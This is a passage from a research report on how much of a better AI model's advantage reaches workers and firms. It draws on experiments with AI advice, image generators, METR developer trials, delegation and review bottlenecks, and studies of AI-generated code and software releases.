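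The paradox depends on the firm being unable to see whether the manager checks each memo. With that information, it could pay for the effort directly, at $1 a memo. It would also help if the AI's mistakes were predictable. Suppose all the new AI's errors occur in the tenth of memos that involve foreign currencies. Then one in ten of those memos is wrong, and a $10 bonus is enough to get them checked, at an average cost of $1 each. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI with clear strengths and weaknesses over AI that is equally reliable at everything. Cachon also told Wharton Human AI Research that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. In the invented case, halving the effort of checking would halve the bonus.

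### Updating

After a few months, the manager knows that the model is good at comparing prices and bad at reading delivery clauses, and so checks the clauses more closely. Then the company installs a newer model that makes fewer mistakes, but some of them are in the price comparisons.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game in which players sorted objects as defective or sound. An AI advised them and was right 80% of the time. Players who accepted its advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead buy a perfect answer, but then earned nothing for that object.

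Always accepting Marvin's advice earned nothing on average, so players had to learn when the advice was wrong. Marvin's mistakes followed a rule; for example, it might be wrong on every blue square. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time.

Players did better when the update removed old mistakes without adding new ones. When it introduced new kinds of mistakes, they did worse than players who had kept the 80% version, because they first had to learn where the updated version failed.

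A few new mistakes can do so much harm because of the payments. In the worst case, the new version makes all its mistakes on objects where players had learned to trust it.

| Earnings per 100 objects, for a player who has learned the old rule and keeps to it | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, 80% right | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New AI, 85% right, no new mistakes | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
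| New AI, 85% right, only new mistakes | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |

If the AI makes no new mistakes, the player loses nothing and can later earn up to $3.40 by noticing where the AI has improved. If it makes only new mistakes, the player loses almost all the earnings until they learn the new rule.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the table's worst case it is 65/80, or 81%. They also trained simple prediction programs to forecast reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The versions trained on 5,000 were more accurate overall, but their compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%.

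Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for mistakes the old one did not make. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a strong one noticeably reduced accuracy.

A chatbot's mistakes rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so users may have a less exact sense of when to trust it. An update would then make less of their knowledge outdated, but its new weaknesses would be harder to discover. The loss in the game was also temporary, since players' results settled down again once they had adjusted.

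### What a wrong belief about the AI costs

Qi and Wang worked out mathematically what happens when people adjust their checking to a mistaken idea of the AI's ability. Their worker handles a series of similar projects. Each takes a fixed setup time, t₀, and then the AI attempts it. The worker spends a further time t on reviewing and correcting the result. The chance that a project succeeds is

1 − e^(−αs − t),

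where s is the scale of the AI and α is how well scale turns into success on this kind of work. Their product, αs, is the AI's capability. Without review, an AI with a capability of 0.20 succeeds 18% of the time, and one with 0.69 succeeds half the time. With time measured in hours, an hour of review rescues 63% of the projects that the AI got wrong.

If the worker has C hours in total, expected output is

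(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀).

Longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the review time t that seems to give the highest output. A worker who judges the AI correctly cuts review time as the AI improves, completes more projects, and never ends up with lower output.

Suppose a worker thinks the AI is twice as capable as it is. In this table, setup takes one hour and output is measured in successful projects per hour worked, so t₀ and C are both 1.

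| True capability | Review per project (hours) | Projects per hour | Share that succeed | Output | Output with accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 | 0.47 | 68% | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 52% | 0.338 | 0.351 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 38% | 0.323 | 0.372 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1.00 | 30% | 0.295 | 0.383 |

The AI helps this worker at first. But as it improves from 0.20 to 0.35, output falls by 13% and ends up below what the worker achieved without AI. At 0.35 the worker believes the AI succeeds half the time. Review then seems worth less than moving on to the next project, so the worker stops reviewing. In fact 70% of the projects fail, and some review would have rescued many of them.

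The reversal is temporary. Once the worker has stopped reviewing, they have no more effort to withdraw, so every further improvement in the AI raises output. Output passes its no-AI level again at a capability of about 0.38 and its earlier peak at about 0.41. Small overestimates don't cause a reversal. With a one-hour setup, the worker has to overestimate the AI by about 40% before an improvement can lower output, and by about 80% before output can fall below the no-AI level.

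Underestimating the AI is less harmful than overestimating it. A worker who thinks the AI is half as capable as it is produces 0.349, 0.367 and 0.376 at the three capability levels in the table. This worker spends too long reviewing each project, so any cut in review time brings them closer to the best plan and adds to the AI's direct benefit. A worker who overestimates the AI already reviews too little and gets further from the best plan with each cut.

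Setup time limits output however good the AI becomes. Even with a perfect AI and no review, the worker needs an hour to set up each project, so they can finish at most C/t₀, or one project per hour. That is about three times the output without AI. Halving the setup time would double the limit. This is Amdahl's law again, with setup as the part of the job that doesn't get faster.

Overestimation hurts a firm more than these figures suggest, because the firm pays for the AI on every project. Overconfident workers start more projects and fail at more of them, so profit falls more steeply than output. Qi and Wang warn that firms encourage overestimation when they judge employees by how much they use AI. Mild underestimation can raise profit, since workers then take on fewer projects and check each one more carefully.

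Qi and Wang give reasons why experience may not correct people's beliefs about AI. Models change every few months and perform differently from task to task. People also tend to learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. A manager who rejects a recommended supplier, for example, never sees how that supplier would have performed.

All of this comes from a model. Qi and Wang had no data on how far real workers misjudge AI, and nobody has observed the fall from 0.338 to 0.295 in a workplace. They assume that review can repair a project but never spoil one, which the results on editing contradict. They also assume that workers overestimate every new AI by the same proportion, although a run of failed projects would probably make people more careful.

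The table's reversal also applies only to a weak AI. With a one-hour setup, even a fully informed worker should stop reviewing once the AI succeeds half the time. But if setup takes nine hours, reviewing is worthwhile until the AI succeeds 90% of the time, because a failed project wastes more preparation. Overestimation could then cause harm with far more capable models.

### Which losses a better model could reduce

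A model's higher success rate does little by itself to help someone who leaves out a crucial fact or overrates their own judgement. Some other improvements could reduce these losses directly, but the experiments above did not test most of them.

| Source of loss | What it limits | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Quality | A model that asks for missing facts or finds them in the user's files |
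| Setup time | Speed | A model that needs less explanation |
| Poor judgement of advice | Quality | Evidence that people can check for themselves |
| Harmful edits | Quality, and speed if the edits take long | A model that points out errors in the user's changes |
| Too little checking | Quality | A model that marks the passages most likely to be wrong |
| Too much checking | Speed | The same marks, if people have reason to trust them |
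| New kinds of mistake | Quality, until people adjust | An update that keeps what the old model got right |

The time people need for setup and checking can limit how much a whole team gets done, as when finished code waits in a queue for someone to review it. Faster models would lengthen the queue, but models whose work takes less time to check would shorten it.

The loss from people misjudging AI advice is probably the hardest for a better model to reduce. Even with a perfect AI, described as almost perfect, recruiters scored about 15 points below the AI itself. An employer can avoid much of that loss without a new model by letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high, as in the fact-checking experiment. This works only if the AI's confidence is accurate and the employer is willing to let it decide.

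## Do people and organisations learn to get more from better models?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted about an hour or less, so participants had little time to learn what their model could do. If people recover the lost advantage with practice, the low pass-through in these experiments applies only to their early use of a new model. The best evidence that practice has this effect comes from an experiment in which people repeatedly tried to recreate the same picture.

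### The same prompts on two image models

In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned 1,893 people to three groups, each using an image generator, which turns a written prompt into a picture. One group used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and another used its successor, DALL-E 3. The third also used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without the participants' knowledge. Participants did not know which model they had.

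Each participant had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was among the closest 20%. The models had no memory of earlier attempts, so apart from luck, people could improve the picture only by writing a better prompt.

People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target, by 0.19 standard deviations on average. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting over. To find out how much the new prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts through both models and scored similarity to the target on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

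| Prompts written by users of | Pictures made by | Similarity, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | – |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | No clear difference |

The new model therefore accounts for 51% of the improvement, and the users' new prompts for the other 49%. Judging by the published p-value, the users' share could be from about a tenth to nearly two thirds.

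If the gain on unchanged prompts counts as the model's standalone improvement, pass-through was 0.0164/0.0084, or about 195%. Testing each model with the best possible prompts might have shown a larger standalone gain, and so a lower pass-through. Still, people's response to a better model can clearly add to its advantage.

They learned this by trial and error, without training. Weaker performers gained more from the new model when the prompts stayed the same, but the benefit from new prompts did not clearly depend on skill.

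However, the task was unusually easy to learn from, because participants saw the target next to their own attempts and could tell within moments whether a change had helped. Someone writing a memo about suppliers has no ideal version to compare their draft with.

Having GPT-4 rewrite users' prompts was not a substitute for users learning to write better ones. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning when the user wanted an exact copy.

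### When a better model makes people try less

Jahani and colleagues argue that a more capable model encourages users to put more effort into their prompts. In their formula for quality, Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), this is true only while results are fairly poor. Once the best attainable quality is above 0.63, a better model leads users to put in less effort, because they can get a good result without the extra effort.

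The next table shows two successive doublings of the model's capacity, θ, for a user to whom each unit of effort costs 0.1.

| | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Quality with the old model | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| New model, same effort as before | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| New model, effort adjusted | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The user's response adds 0.24 to a gain of 0.16 in the first doubling, but subtracts 0.04 from a gain of 0.24 in the second. The user is still better off, because the effort they save is worth slightly more to them than the quality they lose.

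The formula covers only how hard people try, not whether they find better ways to ask. It is still a reason not to assume that users will double the gain from today's language models, as they did with an early image generator, because today's models already do many tasks well.

### Habits that suit an AI partner

People can also learn to work differently with a model. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) had 2,234 people make advertisements for a think tank. Each person worked with either another participant or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, without knowing which. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures in a shared workspace. The teams made 11,024 advertisements in 40-minute sessions.

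In Ju and Aral's study, people with an AI partner each produced 50% more advertisements than people with a human partner. That was about three quarters of the output of a human pair, so the AI only partly replaced a second person. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the AI teams' text 0.33 points higher than the human teams' and their pictures 0.13 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

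People treated the AI less like a colleague. They sent 25% more messages about the task and 18% fewer social or emotional ones, and they made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. Those who sent more messages about the task got better ratings, while those who sent more social messages got worse ones.

This link may not be causal. Ju and Aral assigned people's partners at random, but not their writing style, and more capable participants may have been more likely to keep to the task. If the style does help, it would be easy to teach.

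Delegation would be harder to teach as a general rule. People who left more of the text to the AI produced better text but not better pictures, and their advertisements were more alike. Delegating the text and choosing the pictures oneself suits a model that writes well but has poor visual judgement. With a model that had better visual judgement, choosing the pictures oneself would waste time. The experiment used only one AI agent, so it can't show whether good habits help more with a stronger one.

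### Developers who thought they were faster

People can adjust their habits only if they notice what works. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced software developers did not notice whether AI was saving them time (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

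Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Lack of practice may explain part of the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But the developers could choose when to use the AI, and they used it because they wrongly expected it to help. Someone who believes a tool saves 20% of their time has little reason to change how they use it.

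### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The results looked better than those of the first trial.

| | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
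| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR does not trust these later figures. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

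In an invented example, a developer has ten small tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one large task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 21, or by almost half. If the developer leaves the large task out of a trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

Newer tools made task time harder to measure. By late 2025 many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run programs on their own. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some chose different kinds of task because they had an agent, or wrote more tests and documentation than they would have by hand.

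METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Even a reliable figure would not show that people had learned, because the models improved and agents became common between the two trials, while developers also gained months of practice. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same new tool to people with different amounts of practice, or give practised users the old tool again.

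### Two newer comparisons of models

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot from November that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Because everyone had AI and worked on the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suit AI best.

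People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The better model's advantage clearly reached people within a working day. But this speedup doesn't measure pass-through, which also depends on how much faster Fable 5 would have been on its own. As in the image experiment, participants could check the result of each change, in this case by running the script to see whether it had become faster.

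A better model may make less difference to a developer's ordinary work. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and its users went back mostly to Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard studied how this affected how much of their work was merged, meaning accepted into a project's code. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that merge rates barely changed. Hua also found no reliable rise after five model upgrades in 2026, but starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference.

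Both results can be right. Merging work depends on colleagues reviewing it, and they may have been as busy as before. A count of merges also doesn't capture any change in the size or difficulty of the accepted work, and developers may have worked longer hours while Fable 5 was unavailable. Hua did not assign models at random, and the step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 differs from the step from Opus 4.6.

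### What experienced users report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers and academics, how much AI helped them. People who had used AI for longer, or who used it more, reported larger gains. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027.

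This is consistent with people learning to get more from AI. But the models also improved over the same period, and people whose work suits AI may have started earlier and used it more. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

METR is also cautious about the size of the gains. Its own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI in 2025, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

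People reported a bigger gain in speed (a median of three times) than in value. METR attributes this to people taking on work that AI makes quick but that matters less. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

AI companies' own figures have similar problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes an internal Anthropic study in which staff reported large gains and merged more changes per engineer per day. The reported gains are self-assessments by employees of the company that sells the tool. The count of merged changes measures volume, which the review points out is not productivity in the strict sense.

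### What spending shows

What people will pay for AI may not be much more reliable than what they say about it. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but the question was hypothetical, and some answers exceeded the person's whole estimated salary. The developers who stayed out of METR's trial gave up real money, but the pay had been reduced to $50 an hour, which made it easier to turn down.

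Both examples compare having AI with not having it. Customers who pay extra for a stronger model must think it is better, but the price doesn't show how much of its advantage they realise. Suppose a developer's time costs $100 an hour and a stronger model costs $2 an hour more than a weaker one. The stronger model pays for itself if it saves 72 seconds an hour, so a firm would be right to buy it even if nearly all its advantage on tests were lost in use.

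Buyers can also be wrong about what they get. The developers in the 2025 trial thought the tool saved them 20% of their time and would presumably have paid for it, but it was slowing them down. People may also pay for comfort. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. When their employer pays, people can keep a subscription for that comfort even if the tool has no effect on their work.

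Total spending is even weaker evidence about people, because it includes spending on software that calls a model automatically. In that software, a better model improves the result without anyone having to ask for the improvement, judge it or edit it.

A company may not know what it is paying for, either. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that one executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what value the spending had created.

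### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Firms may have more to learn than their employees do. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric motor, which took decades to change factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected the machines to the shafts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts. They saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but productivity in American factories surged only in the 1920s.

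On this account, a factory gains little from a better motor while the shafts are still in place. A firm that keeps its old approvals and meetings could likewise gain little from a better AI model.

Companies' reports from late 2026 fit that description. Brian Elliott, who works for a workplace consultancy, told Peck that individuals report gains while their companies see almost no results. He added that AI has made writing code faster but hasn't sped up decisions about what to do with it. Other executives said that whole workflows might need a redesign. Some of the people making this case sell help with such redesigns, but Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public, also named organisations' resistance to change as an obstacle.

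Data from software teams suggest that when individual developers speed up, the bottleneck moves to code review. According to *Vibe Coding*, Faros, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams, tracked 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer both grew several times faster than those gains.

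Workers can't clear such queues on their own. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* describes a randomised trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. In the second half of the six-month study, people who actively used AI spent about two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no clear sign that the time went into other tasks or that the way people worked had changed much. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they need other people to agree before they can drop a weekly meeting or an approval step.

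Some delays have little to do with learning. Rob Hornby of the consultancy AlixPartners told Peck that firms stop projects when they fear being liable for an AI agent's mistakes. A bank, for example, might have to pay if an agent bought something a customer didn't want.

The history of electricity can't show that AI will follow the same path. David chose a technology that did eventually raise productivity, and companies would also see weak results from AI if there were little to gain. A better test would take firms switching to the same new model and compare those that have redesigned their work with those that haven't. If David's account applies, the firms that have redesigned their work should gain much more.

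### Learning while the models keep changing

Factory owners could take years to redesign their factories because electric motors kept working in much the same way. But by the time a firm has spent a year reorganising around a particular AI model, several newer ones will have come out.

Whether this matters depends on how much of the learning carries over to later models. Suppose a new model arrives every four months and is worth 10 points more than the last one. People get 5 of those points at once and the other 5 only after four months of practice. If everything they learn works with later models, they will have 95 of the possible 100 points just after the tenth upgrade, and they will get the remaining 5 four months later. If each new model makes the previous lessons useless, they will have only 50, and the gap grows by 5 points with every release.

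Real skills lie somewhere in between. Someone who has learned to describe a picture precisely, or to mention the supplier's late deliveries, can use that skill with the next model too. But knowledge of a model's particular mistakes can become harmful when the model changes, as it did for the players in Bansal and colleagues' sorting game. Jahani and colleagues warn that people who fit their prompts too closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next.

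Individual users can probably learn fast enough to keep up with new models when feedback is quick, since people in the image experiment needed less than half an hour. When feedback is slow, such as when it takes months to find out whether a recommended supplier was any good, the model will often have changed before users have learned when to trust it.

Firms face the same choice on a larger scale. Automated tests that catch faulty code will still work when a firm changes models, much as a factory with a motor on every machine could later install better motors. But a checklist based on one model's known weaknesses needs rewriting after each release.

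## What changes when AI does whole tasks and people only set and check them?

Many of the losses described so far happen in the middle of a task, when a person edits a good draft or overrules sound advice. Delegating the whole task leaves fewer points where part of the gain can be lost. The human cap that Cowen describes then matters less with each step people hand over to the AI. But they still have to check the result, which takes time.

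### Delegate, check and redo

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study that compares AI models with industry experts on tasks from real paid work, includes a simple calculation of what delegation saves. The AI produces a draft and an expert reviews it. If the draft is good enough, the expert uses it. If not, the expert does the task by hand. Leaving out the few minutes the AI needs, the expected time is

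review time + (1 − success rate) × human time.

Suppose a task takes an expert 400 minutes by hand and reviewing an AI's draft takes 100. After each failed draft, the expert could ask the AI for a new one instead of taking over. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected time is 100 minutes divided by that chance.

| Drafts that are good enough | Time if the expert redoes failures | Speed-up | Time if the AI tries again | Speed-up |
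|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 400 min | 1.0 | 400 min | 1.0 |
| 40% | 340 min | 1.2 | 250 min | 1.6 |
| 80% | 180 min | 2.2 | 125 min | 3.2 |
| 95% | 120 min | 3.3 | 105 min | 3.8 |
| 100% | 100 min | 4.0 | 100 min | 4.0 |

Below a success rate of 25%, reviewing drafts takes more time than it saves, so the firm gains nothing when a model improves from 10% to 20%. Above that point, if the expert redoes failures, each additional percentage point saves four minutes. Doubling the success rate from 40% to 80% raises the speed-up from 1.2 to 2.2. However good the model becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 4, because the review still takes 100 minutes. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, with review as the part that doesn't get faster.

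As models improve, a firm should therefore care less about the next model's success rate and more about how quickly people can review its work. At a success rate of 40%, a perfect model would save another 240 minutes, but at 95% it would save only 20. Halving the review time would save 50 minutes in either case.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, uses OpenAI's figures to recalculate the speed-up for a subset of the *GDPval* tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and reviewing a draft took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's work 39% of the time. The speed-up is 1.12 if the expert redoes every failed draft, and 1.39 if the AI keeps trying until a draft passes. OpenAI's announcement mentioned a speed-up of about 100, but that counts only the time the model takes.

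The low speed-up of 1.12 depends on the assumption that a failed draft is worthless, but an expert would often repair the draft rather than start from scratch. If repairs took no time, the speed-up would be 3.56, and *Counting the Bandages* concludes that the true figure could be anywhere between the two. For example, if a repair took half as long as doing the task from scratch, the speed-up would be 1.7.

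With *GDPval*'s times and no repairs, a newer model that succeeded 80% of the time would give a speed-up of 2.1. This assumes its mistakes are no harder to find than GPT-5's.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft. When they miss some, the work appears to go faster. In the 400-minute example, suppose that 80% of drafts are good and the reviewer accepts a quarter of the bad ones. The expected time drops from 180 to 160 minutes because nobody spends time correcting the mistakes the reviewer missed, but one finished task in twenty is faulty.

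### One check for several steps

A firm can get past the limit set by review if one check covers more work. In Demirer and colleagues' model of chained tasks, a person checks only the end of a chain of AI steps. Adding a step therefore requires no extra checking but makes a failure somewhere in the chain more likely.

The job of the data scientist from the start of this report includes fetching data, analysing it and drafting a report. Suppose each of these steps takes an hour by hand and any check takes 40 minutes. The AI gets the fetching and the drafting right 95% of the time but is weaker at the analysis. As in *GDPval*, a person redoes whatever fails. If the AI does all three steps in a chain and the chain fails, the person redoes all three.

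| AI's success rate at the analysis | Person does the analysis, two checks | AI does all three steps, one check |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 146 min | 155 min |
| 50% | 146 min | 139 min |
| 80% | 146 min | 90 min |
| 95% | 146 min | 66 min |

The chain becomes faster once the AI gets the analysis right about 46% of the time. Below that rate, the data scientist gains nothing from a model that is better at analysis. Around it, a small improvement removes an hour of manual work and one of the two checks at once. The firms in Gans and Goldfarb's model also adopted automation in bundles, but because of how workers used the freed time.

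If the AI could do only the analysis, delegating it would be worthwhile only above a success rate of 67%. Between 46% and 67%, a person is the better choice for the analysis alone, but the firm still does better to give it to the AI, because having a person do it would break the chain and require a second check. Demirer and colleagues point out that this overturns the usual rule in economics that each step goes to whoever has the comparative advantage in it.

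Chaining also raises the limit on how much time AI can save. With a perfect AI, the three hours of work would take two hours with a check after every step, but only 40 minutes with a single check at the end.

The weak point is the assumption that a report takes the same time to check however much of the work behind it the AI did. A reader of the final report may not notice that the data left out a month of sales. If tracing such errors took the data scientist 15 extra minutes for each hidden step, the success rate needed to make the chain worthwhile would rise from 46% to 64%.

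The order of tasks also affects how much an AI can do before a person checks its work. To prepare a lecture, a teacher does background research, drafts slides and invents examples one after another, so an AI can do all of it before the teacher looks at the result. A tutor does similar tasks, but between exchanges with the student, so there is no long sequence to delegate. In the longer run, a firm can also change how it divides tasks into jobs. Demirer and colleagues describe a firm that replaces several specialists with one person, possibly less skilled, who oversees a sequence of tasks done by AI and checks the output.

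A test of the model combined lists of the tasks in each occupation with records of what people use Claude for. Steps done by AI tended to be next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of steps suitable for AI, those with scattered suitable steps used AI for fewer of them. Similar steps were more likely to be done by AI in occupations where AI also did the neighbouring steps. All three results fit the model, but they are correlations, and the order of steps in each occupation came from a GPT model's description rather than from watching people work.

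### Half a million lines in eleven days

Delegation has gone furthest in software, where an agent can write code, run it and correct its own mistakes before anyone checks the work. In Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, AI agents produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

That is almost 49,000 lines a day. The engineer would have had to read about 80 lines a minute, ten hours a day, to read them all, so reading can't have been the main check.

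A port is one of the tasks best suited to delegation. It recreates existing software in another programming language or for another system, so nobody has to decide what the program should do, and developers can check the new version by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. Most software has no finished version to compare it with. This is also a single success, and people who abandon an AI-written port are less likely to report it.

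### A company that doubled its output

A more ordinary case comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which someone normally reviews before it is merged into the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

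The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues also compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. But those methods tend to underestimate an effect that grows over time, as this one seemed to.

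The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The number of bug fixes grew even faster, which could mean that developers were clearing a backlog or that there were more new bugs to fix.

The added work then had to go through review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

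The reviews that people still did were also less likely to include comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, the same as before, but approved twice as many without comment. As a result, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

It is hard to tell whether quality suffered. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but neither measure would detect code that is hard to maintain or a security hole that nobody has found yet.

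Where people stayed involved, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month. The delay probably came from the reviewing itself and not from repairs, because He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision.

The company was also an unusually favourable place for delegation. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and the monthly cost of Claude Code per developer rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older projects, an increase that could be due to chance. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical company should expect.

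### From code to software that people use

Developers can submit more pull requests without producing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

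Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work while the developer watches brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the three together raised the number of projects developers worked on by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by only 30%.

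The table shows separately what autocomplete and supervised agents added at each stage.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers may start using AI just when they begin a busy project, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. To see how much this matters, Demirer, Musolff and Yang applied the same method to two products without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits for one and a 23% increase for the other. Some of the measured effect of AI could therefore reflect this timing, but not most of it.

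To explain the shrinking gains, they used a formula in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as reviewing and testing. The autocomplete data fit best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code makes up for very little missing effort at later stages. By their estimates, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing else changed.

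Supervised agents have already exceeded that limit, with 20% more releases, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Agents that work on their own also open pull requests. They increased developers' pull requests by 72% but their commits by only 34%. So a model that only wrote code faster would now add almost nothing to releases, while one that could take over testing or review might add a lot.

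The last stage is finding users. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser also rose. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no rise in the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. In the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

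The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may not have time to try so many. The figures are consistent with either explanation, and they leave out software that companies build for their own use, where AI may help most.

### A lasting bottleneck or an early stage?

The researchers expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow because they think better AI will be able to address the human bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

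Their data partly support this. Among developers who adopted Claude Code at release, the effect on commits stabilized under two earlier models, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study. Demirer, Musolff and Yang conclude that better models, not practice, were the main cause.

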